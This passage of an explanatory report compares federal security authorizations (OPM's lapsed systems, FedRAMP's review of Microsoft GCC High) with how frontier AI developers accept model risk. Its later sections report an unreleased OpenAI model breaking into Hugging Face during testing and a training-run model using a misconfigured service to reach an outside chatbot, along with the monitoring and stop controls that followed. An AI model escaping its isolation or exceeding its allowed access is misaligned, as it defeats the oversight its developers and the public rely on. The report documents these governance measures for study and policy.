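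Victims can successfully sue a company only if they can identify it as the one that harmed them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from a defendant's inability to pay. Identity theft is a likely example. Someone whose Social Security number has leaked from four companies may be unable to show which leak a criminal used, even if all four companies could afford the damages.

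Compulsory insurance can help when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes. A company that might go bankrupt has little reason to buy full coverage voluntarily. In Shavell's $30,000 example, seven-tenths of the premium would cover damages the buyer would never have paid. If the law requires coverage and the insurer can check the company's precautions, the company pays for the risk it creates through its premium. But if the insurer can't check them, the company may take less care than before, because its own assets are no longer at stake. Security precautions are difficult to check. An insurer can confirm that a retailer bought security keys more easily than it can tell whether staff bypass them on busy days.

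Lawmakers could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out some companies that can afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Requiring its owner to have $2 million could close a plant worth running.

Regulators can require the $5 million safeguard before the system operates, so the rule works even if the company could never pay for a disaster. FedRAMP does something similar when it revokes the certification of a cloud provider that misses its deadlines. But a regulator has to know which safeguards to require, and a company that complies still doesn't pay for any remaining harm. Criminal penalties can deter executives who have little money to lose, but trials and prisons are expensive, and holding someone responsible can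 be hard even in a civil court, as the SolarWinds case shows.

There is some evidence that legal pressure improves security. In the survey ITPro reported, 44% of respondents said greater accountability had led their company to introduce processes to reduce its cyber exposure. The figure is self-reported, and a new process might mean better controls or only more careful paperwork.

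## How are authorizations audited, and do the audits change anything?

Several kinds of auditor check US federal systems, and their job is to distinguish better controls from more careful paperwork. They find many weaknesses, and agencies repair some of them. But at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, in 2014, and at FedRAMP ten years later, officials kept systems with doubtful security in use largely because many people already depended on them.

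### Who checks what

| Checker | Who pays | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Control assessor | The agency that runs the system | One system's controls |
| Third-party assessor | The cloud provider under review | One cloud service |
| Inspector general | Congress | One agency's security program, every year |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Many agencies at once, periodically |

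The control assessor examines the system most directly. On the grants website, the assessor can open the maintenance page and check whether a password alone is enough to get in. A third-party assessor does similar work on a cloud service, but depends on the provider for much of the evidence.

An inspector general is a watchdog inside an agency. Congress funds the office separately to keep it independent, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (EPA OIG). FISMA, the 2014 security law, requires either the inspector general or an outside auditor to evaluate the agency's security program every year. The questions come from the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which OMB wrote with CIGIE, the inspectors general's council.

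For each metric, the inspector general rates the agency on a five-level scale. At level 2, the agency has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently. At level 3 it follows them, and at level 4 it also measures whether they work. OMB considers level 4 effective, though an inspector general may decide that a lower level is good enough for a particular agency. The reviews have become narrower. Inspectors general had to report on 66 metrics in fiscal year 2021, according to DoD OIG's *Management Advisory* (2025), but only 25 in fiscal year 2025.

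These ratings describe how well an agency manages security, so an agency at level 4 can still have a badly protected system. The overall rating is an average, which can hide a serious weakness in one area. In the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), OPM scored 2.49, just below the 2.50 that rounds up to level 3. The auditors relied partly on data from OPM's computers and did not have time to verify it.

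The yearly ratings don't directly test an authorizing official's judgment. An auditor can check that an authorization exists, is current and rests on a proper assessment, without asking whether the official should have accepted the risk.

The Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program* (2025) came closer. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who also covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), found that the bureau was letting authorizations lapse on many systems and instead using "risk acceptance memorandums" with no documented analysis of the risk. The inspector general told the bureau to check whether each existing memorandum followed a complete review, and to do more analysis or add controls where necessary. The bureau agreed. The audit checked whether anyone had reasons for accepting the risk, but did not assess whether those reasons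 were good.

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, works mostly from other people's findings. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) draws on agencies' reports and performance data and on interviews with officials. This approach lets GAO compare agencies, but any mistake in an inspector general's rating can carry over into GAO's totals.

### What the yearly reviews find

Inspectors general rate most large agencies' security programs as not effective. In fiscal year 2020 they rated the programs of seven of the 23 large civilian agencies effective, and the share had stayed between 22% and 30% since 2017, according to GAO. The number was eight in fiscal year 2022, and OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) again counted eight large agencies with effective programs, along with 43 smaller ones.

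OMB's own scores improved much faster. OMB gives agencies up to 100 points for measures such as encryption, timely patching and a second login step. One agency scored above 90 in fiscal year 2022, and 12 did the next year. The two results are compatible, because an agency can install better tools without measuring whether its whole program works. Inspectors general also recorded improvement on 18 of their 20 core metrics, so many agencies were probably getting better without reaching level 4.

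Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics don't always give an accurate picture of a security program and should take more account of risk, staffing and an agency's size. GAO made two recommendations for changes in January 2024, and both were still open as of February 2025.

Results for fiscal year 2025 vary widely. EPA OIG rated its agency at level 4 overall. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but reached the top level in the tenth, incident response. The CFPB dropped from level 4 to level 2 in one year.

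The CFPB's fall followed a sudden loss of staff. At the start of 2025, about 65 people worked on its security program, two-thirds of them contractors. By the end of February, after the bureau had ended contracts for monitoring and testing, contractors made up only a quarter of the remaining team, which implies a team of about 30 at most. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (2026) adds that one of the three systems chosen for detailed testing was running without an authorization or an equivalent risk assessment.

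Government-wide totals for expired authorizations and overdue repairs are harder to find than ratings. The DoD OIG recommended that the Defense Department ensure that its components accurately report their systems' authorization status, but the department blacked out the details in the public version.

In fiscal year 2025, 35 of OPM's systems had more than 740 controls that were partly or wholly unsatisfied, yet the agency had only 208 plans of action and milestones open. One plan can cover several controls, and an official who accepts a weakness doesn't have to list it for repair. But nobody may be tracking some of the unlisted weaknesses, and the two totals alone don't show which were accepted and which were overlooked.

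Agencies act on audits, but slowly. The CFPB's inspector general closed three of 11 earlier recommendations in 2025 and made six new ones, which left 14 open. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an outside firm working for the inspector general closed six and left 19 open, only two of them new, according to ExecutiveGov. The department did not accept the recommendations. It argued that the auditors had not fully captured the current state of its program, as MeriTalk's *Audit faults VA FISMA compliance but agency disagrees* explains.

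### Do authorized systems suffer fewer breaches?

OMB's incident figures can't be used to answer this question, because they don't separate systems with a valid authorization from systems without one. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal year 2023, up 9.9% from the year before. Nearly all were minor or turned out to be nothing, and 11 were major. Agencies attributed the increase mainly to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they track incidents, so an agency can look less secure after improving its monitoring.

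Dividing the incidents by authorization status would help but wouldn't be enough. Sensitive systems may get more careful reviews and attract more attackers, which would make authorization look useless. Lapsed authorizations may be most common in badly managed offices, whose systems would be easier to break into for other reasons. A fairer study would compare similar systems in the same agency, or the same systems before and after their authorizations lapsed.

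OPM's inspector general made a more limited claim, quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, that a system without a valid authorization isn't necessarily insecure but has a "significantly higher risk of containing unidentified security vulnerabilities." This is plausible, since people find more flaws when they look for them, but it is an auditor's opinion and not a measured difference in breaches.

Individual incidents give mixed evidence on whether reviews prevent security failures. At the Interior Department, a developer changed a security setting in a payroll and personnel system that 36 other agencies used, which let some human resources staff see records they had no right to see. The mistake may have affected about 147,000 people. Investigators found that nobody had assessed the privacy effects of recent changes to the system's design. A timely review might have caught the problem. But in 2023,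 Chinese state hackers broke into a Microsoft cloud service that FedRAMP had authorized.

### The Office of Personnel Management and its 11 systems

OPM's inspector general had complained about authorizations for years, at first with some success. In 2010 the inspector general's office called the agency's incomplete and inconsistent authorization packages a material weakness, its term for a severe failure of control. OPM wrote new procedures and assigned staff to oversee the work, and by 2012 the packages had improved enough for the inspector general to drop that finding.

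Two years later the packages were still satisfactory, but many were late. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (November 2014) reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization during the year had missed the deadline. All 11 kept running, and they made up 23% of OPM's 47 major systems.

Some of the 11 systems were among OPM's most important. Two were shared platforms that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself, so any weakness in the platforms could affect all of those systems. Two others belonged to the office that handled background investigations for security clearances. The inspector general's office co-owned one of the 11, a system for tracking whether OPM had acted on audit recommendations.

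The auditors thought a core cause was that system owners faced no consequences for missing the deadline. Program offices started the process too late or didn't budget for the contractors they needed. The inspector general recommended that the owners' performance standards include having a valid authorization, and that OPM's director "consider shutting down" systems without one.

OPM's chief information officer replied that the agency would keep its authorizations current and avoid any interruption to its work. The officer also disputed the material weakness label and warned that some authorizations might need extensions while OPM rebuilt its network. The inspector general kept the label, pointing out that OPM had already suffered well-publicized breaches that year.

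In June 2015, after the much larger theft of records had become public, Michael Esser, who ran the audits for the inspector general, told a House committee that OPM had not shut down any of the 11 systems (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). The Washington Times (2015) reported that the director had rejected the advice to shut them down. CIO Dive reported that she resigned that July.

The audits don't show that the thieves got in through one of the 11 systems, or that valid authorizations would have stopped them. Other weaknesses may have mattered more. OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases, and none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with their government identity cards. A thorough authorization review should have drawn attention to both problems, but signing the authorization would not have fixed them.

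After the breach, the number of lapsed authorizations rose. The chief information officer had suspended all authorization work in April 2015 while OPM prepared to move its systems to a new environment, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017). The inspector general warned of "extreme risk". OPM later abandoned the move, and the systems stayed in place without valid authorizations. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal year 2015 listed up to 23 such major systems.

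OPM then responded to an audit finding about missing signatures with an "authorization sprint" to get every system signed. Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General*, a news item on that year's audit, that at least 18 systems still had no valid authorization in November 2016. The sprint improved matters, but the inspector general still found a material weakness in 2017. GovCon Wire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017) quotes the main concern, that the sprint's assessors lacked the accurate and complete information they needed for valid decisions about risk. Some of the new signatures therefore had no sound assessment behind them.

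### FedRAMP and Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email, for sensitive government information. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous. The reviewers complained that they could not see enough of the system to judge it, which does not prove that it was insecure.

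The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, after a third-party assessment and its own evaluation, and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP then listed the product on its public marketplace as under review and started its own review that April, but other agencies could adopt the product without waiting for the result.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moved between servers and where software encrypted and decrypted it. These details matter because encryption protects data only on the parts of its route where it is applied. If a server in the middle decrypts an email and passes it along unencrypted, an intruder there can read it, however strong the earlier encryption was.

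Microsoft considered these diagrams too difficult to draw for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, its email service. After several months, the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. One former reviewer said the team "never got past Exchange."

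Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and found other ways to share what FedRAMP wanted. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed the reviewers for asking for drawings without a standard for them. ProPublica's sources said FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the level of detail it expected. Even if the request was unclear, the reviewers still didn't know how the system protected its data.

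#### The assessors Microsoft paid

The third-party assessors should have found the gap first. Microsoft hired Coalfire and later Kratos to assess GCC High. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer cited by ProPublica, both firms privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment, but still recommended the product.

FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns privately, because it recognized that they might not want to criticize a paying client in writing. These warnings may have helped FedRAMP's staff, but an agency official who read only the written assessment would not have seen them and could have accepted a risk that the assessor knew was poorly understood.

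Kratos denies this account. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams and that Kratos would never approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, said the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems as formal findings. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan for not pressing Microsoft hard enough. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

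#### From refusal to authorization

In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of the service, and stole emails from senior officials. FedRAMP had authorized GCC, and a White House official asked for a briefing. That October, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High. The staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still did not have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization.

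At a meeting in December, Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had authorized GCC High, sided with Microsoft and criticized FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. Through the company, she said she stands by her evaluation and that FedRAMP improperly dismissed her department's work. Microsoft says her hiring was not connected to the decisions on GCC High.

FedRAMP's next director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." But it noted that refusing authorization would affect several agencies already using the product, and concluded that authorization with continued oversight was the better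 choice.

FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. In an attached report, which ProPublica describes as a kind of "buyer beware" notice, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to take their questions to Microsoft. An agency that did so would have been asking for information that FedRAMP, with more specialists, had failed to get in more than four years.

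Microsoft says it never received the team's critical findings and that it has since met the authorization's conditions. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide on the risk, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. The authorization is hard to defend by that standard too, because the review team had written that the missing documentation impaired "the ability to make informed risk decisions."

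The Justice Department later learned of one risk from the press. Microsoft had used engineers based in China to maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High, although the department barred non-US citizens from such work. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention these engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has ended the practice.

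### Why refusal gets more expensive

For both agencies, refusal would have caused immediate and obvious harm. If OPM had shut down its two shared platforms, it would have stopped about two-thirds of the systems it ran. If FedRAMP had rejected GCC High, the Justice Department and others would have had to move their email and files or defend using a product that had failed its review.

Suppose a poorly documented cloud service has expected losses $500,000 a year higher than a better-documented rival's, or $2.5 million over five years. Before an agency adopts the first service, choosing the rival would cause a delay costing $1 million. After the agency has moved its files and trained its staff, switching would cost $4 million. These figures are invented.

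| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided by refusing | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost of refusing | $1 million | $4 million |
| Better choice for the agency | Refuse | Sign |

An official who signs after the agency has adopted a service may be making the right decision by then, even though the service is as risky as before. The mistake was letting the agency come to depend on it before anyone finished the review.

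An estimate like the $2.5 million one also requires someone who can see the system well enough to make it. FedRAMP's reviewers could not, and one told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns." An official in this position has to compare a certain, visible disruption with a risk that nobody can quantify, and will probably give the disruption more weight.

Dependence also changes the incentives of suppliers and officials. A supplier has less reason to produce difficult documents once its customers can't easily leave. An official who authorized the system early may defend it, because refusing it later would suggest that the first decision was wrong. ProPublica notes that without FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would have been the official accountable for a serious breach of GCC High.

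Suppliers can also encourage dependence by charging low prices at first. Microsoft offered federal agencies a free security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica found that once agencies had installed it, switching to a competitor was so costly and cumbersome that they had little choice but to pay for the subscription when the trial ended. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for help. ProPublica sees a similar danger in recent deals that let agencies use ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents.

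### Which remedies would help?

The most direct remedy is to finish the review before anyone uses the system, which requires enough reviewers to do it quickly. FedRAMP's slow reviews and backlog led many agencies to start doing their own. Making them wait for years would also have hurt security, since the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the old government data centers. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

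A less demanding option would be to limit the number of users until the review is complete. In 2020, FedRAMP could have asked for a rule that let the Justice Department keep using GCC High but kept other agencies out until Microsoft supplied the diagrams. Microsoft would then have had a good reason to hurry, and refusing authorization in 2023 would have affected one department instead of many.

Expiry dates force a decision only if someone enforces them. OPM had to renew its authorizations every three years, but in 2014 it missed the deadline for 11 systems. The threat to shut down a vital system isn't very credible, so smaller penalties may work better, such as judging system owners on their authorizations, as the inspector general proposed, or freezing new users or functions. FedRAMP plans to revoke the certifications of providers that miss its 2026 deadlines, but it will face the same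 problem if dozens of agencies depend on one of those providers.

Continuous evidence would reveal some problems sooner. If Microsoft had regularly sent FedRAMP data on its scans and repairs from the start, the reviewers might have found fault with them before 2024. But scan results don't show how a system is built, which was the reviewers' main question. Continuous evidence also depends on people and working equipment. The CFPB's monitoring suffered when the contractors left, and in fiscal year 2025 the OPM Office of the Inspector General found that 19 of the 55 systems it examined did not meet even the basic activity-logging requirements.

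Assessors would have more freedom to criticize if the company under review did not choose and pay them. A government office could assign them and pay them from a fee charged to all cloud providers. Inspectors general already do something similar when they hire outside firms. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* came from such a contract, and its 19 recommendations stood despite the department's objections.

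Paying assessors independently would not solve everything, though. FedRAMP's own reviewers did not work for Microsoft, and they couldn't get the diagrams either. OPM's inspector general was independent and reported the lapsed authorizations, but the director kept the systems running. More independent assessors would probably write more candid reports, but the decision would stay with officials who have to face the consequences of refusing.

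An agency can reduce that cost by planning its exit before it signs. It can keep copies of its data in a form that other services can read, retain a second supplier, and test the move on a small office. In the invented example, if these preparations cut the switching cost from $4 million to $2 million, refusal would again be the better choice after adoption. The agency would have to pay for the preparations even if it never left.

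## Who signs off the risk of a frontier AI model today?

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The developer decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, so the executives who would have to refuse a release also run the company that wants to sell the model.

Most of the risk falls on people other than the developer. A model might help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, or find and exploit flaws in well-defended computer systems. It might also act against its developer's wishes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sign-off required only before release would not have covered that model.

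### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, records its acceptance of risk in *risk reports*, which describe its models' risks, its safeguards and its reasons for proceeding. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, calls for a new report every three to six months.

Anthropic's specialists write the report, and other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and these criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans to develop and release models can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only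 if a *marginal risk argument* plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a model adds little risk beyond what other developers' models already pose.

For each threat, the report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, which amounts to residual risk. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk and review noteworthy changes or lapses in the safeguards since the last report.

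An authorizing official signs before a system goes into service, but Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each release. A report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so some of them may have been public for months. Anthropic therefore also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant release decisions, but the policy describes the paperwork for those in much less detail than for the periodic report.

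At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a breach of the policy. Many colleagues might therefore notice if a signer glossed over a known weakness.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The framework's appendix on decision-making defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore delegate the decision itself, whereas NIST lets an authorizing official's representative do almost everything except sign.

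The group works from a capabilities report, which shows whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The thresholds are "High", for models that could significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical", for models that could create a new kind of danger. If a model crosses a threshold, the group also needs a safeguards report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any notable limitations in the information.

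The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, but it makes the advisers consider disruption to the product before the executives have weighed it. The National Bureau of Standards' old division between certifier and accreditor kept advising and deciding further apart.

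OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it concluded that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback), put its largest training run on hold and announced that it would rewrite the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

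So the framework, or at least the concern behind it, stopped some work. But OpenAI was still deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one waiting, which is a bad time to set a standard. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet.

The status of the staff who supply the evidence is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

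### Reviews before, during and after training

The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a problem with deciding which models need attention. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has since divided a model's life into three stages, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains them in detail in Japanese. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. In the internal stage, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The last stage is release to customers. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, a safety review has to evaluate both the model and its safeguards.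 The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions but doesn't have to review every one.

The internal stage is the most important addition. OpenAI calls moving a model out of isolation a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. OpenAI now treats this step as a separate decision, much as a federal agency would probably need a new authorization to connect a test system to its live network.

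A second incident shows why a review at each stage isn't enough by itself. On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

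OpenAI also wants better evidence for the reviews. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the documents OpenAI's reviewers see now may fall well short of one.

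### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body judges its safety case adequate. The framework does not name an individual who is accountable for that decision.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, comes closer to the federal process. Staff must argue, in a written recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. The executives make the final decision, though they too can delegate it.

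### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which all four of these developers have signed. The code includes a formal step for accepting risk, the *systemic risk acceptance determination*. A systemic risk is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from such a model.

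The developer first defines measurable tiers for each risk, usually based on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept and why. It then compares the model with those tiers and may go ahead only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then reassess the risk.

The comparison has to include a *safety margin*, because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a model completes eight of the ten steps needed to break into a well-defended network. It fails the test, but customers may have better tools for it within three months. A developer with a sensible margin would treat the model as if it had passed.

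Under the code, a developer sets its risk tolerance before deciding whether to accept the risk, as in the security standards. But the developer chooses its own tiers, so the code controls the order of these decisions much more than the level of risk.

The code also calls for the developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking that the process works. The owner's role is similar to a risk owner's in a security program.

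California requires less under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

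SB 53 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require anyone to sign an acceptance of the risk. A developer could comply by publishing a fairly permissive framework and following it. Neither law requires a government official to approve a model before release.

#### How OpenAI turns the rules into a procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws. Suppose a new model does unusually well on tests of finding software flaws. OpenAI compares the results with three tiers of cyber risk. If it can't rule out that the model has reached a higher tier, it may apply the safety margin by treating the model as being in that tier. It then considers how likely and how large the harm would be with the safeguards in place. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model without further safeguards.

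If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". For the cyber model, one condition might be that users find a reliable way around the filter that blocks requests for attack code. The letter for the grants system ended with a similar list of conditions.

For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Every six months, it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, the model's abilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. The first exception is risky if OpenAI applies it mechanically, because the threats can change even when the model doesn't, as they did for the hospital's MRI scanner.

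The framework assigns responsibility mainly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and so is OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, whose board oversees systemic risk there. The document names no person as the owner of any particular risk, though it is a public summary and the full EU framework may say more. OpenAI aligns its information security program with ISO 27001, under which risk owners approve residual risks. This gives the public more reason to expect a named owner for a flaw in OpenAI's network than for the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon.

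### How the sign-offs compare with a federal authorization

The table compares the published procedures. Each company may have internal rules that are stricter.

| Element | Federal authorization | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signer | One authorizing official | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Evidence package | Security plan, assessment report, plan of action and milestones | Risk report and internal feedback | Capabilities report and safeguards report |
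| List of open weaknesses | Yes, with dates for repairs | Discussed in the risk report, with separate public safety goals | Notable limitations in the safeguards report |
| Conditions | Terms in the signed letter | Keep to the safeguards described, or report changes | Required safeguards, and events that would undermine the decision |
| End date | A fixed date or ongoing review | None, but a new report every three to six months | None, but a six-monthly check under the EU rules |
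| Power to refuse | The official can deny or withdraw authorization | The two signers, plus the board and Trust in marginal risk cases | Leadership, under board oversight |
| Independence from the product's success | Varies, but the signer must work for the government | Low for the signers, higher for the Trust | Low for leadership, probably higher for the board committee |

The developers match the federal process fairly well on evidence, and Anthropic issues reports more often than most military authorizations are renewed. The developers are weaker on unresolved problems, because neither company's published procedure requires a list of known weaknesses with an owner and a repair date for each. Agencies keep such lists and often miss the repair dates, but an inspector general can at least count how many repairs are overdue.

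The largest difference is who may accept risk on the public's behalf. NIST reserves that decision for government personnel, while an AI developer makes it for people who may never have used its products.

The signers also have opposite incentives. Fear of blame makes some military authorizing officials cautious. An AI company's chief executive has reason to favor release, because a delay immediately loses sales and perhaps the company's lead, while a catastrophe may never happen and could do far more damage than the company could pay for. Even an executive with good intentions will find it easier to believe that the safeguards are good enough.

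### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria are grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The governance criteria include whether each key risk has an owner and whether anyone independent audits the process.

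Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state their risk tolerance in numbers or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Both gaps weaken a sign-off because the person signing has no fixed limit to apply, and outsiders can't tell when that person should have refused.

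The study graded documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own rules, or behave better than its score suggests. It also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, which would probably raise the company's score on disclosure and lower it on commitments to pause.

### Anthropic's change of promise

Until 2026, Anthropic promised to limit the absolute risk from its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

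Anthropic replaced this promise with a new version in February (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes its own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its risk reports, it weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and can take competitors' conduct into account.

Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its main reason. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

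The old promise to pause at a threshold also had a practical problem, since it was worth less if nobody could tell where the threshold was. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but found the assessment more subjective than it would like.

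Still, Anthropic loosened its limit as its models were approaching it. This is the danger with any tolerance a company sets after seeing the residual risk. The old policy required Anthropic to refuse to proceed in certain circumstances, while the new one mostly requires it to explain why it went ahead. Anthropic would also judge whether the benefits of its own product justify the risk to everyone else.

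Anthropic still makes some firm promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead on a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay as needed to match them. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Between these two situations, where some competitors are careful and others aren't, it has not promised to delay.

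### The marginal risk argument

The argument is easiest to accept when a dangerous capability is already widely available, because refusing to sell a product that criminals can get elsewhere protects very few people. The argument is more troubling when every seller uses it.

Suppose several developers have models that could help an attacker cause a catastrophe, and the attacker needs only one of those models.

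| Developers with such a model | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00% |
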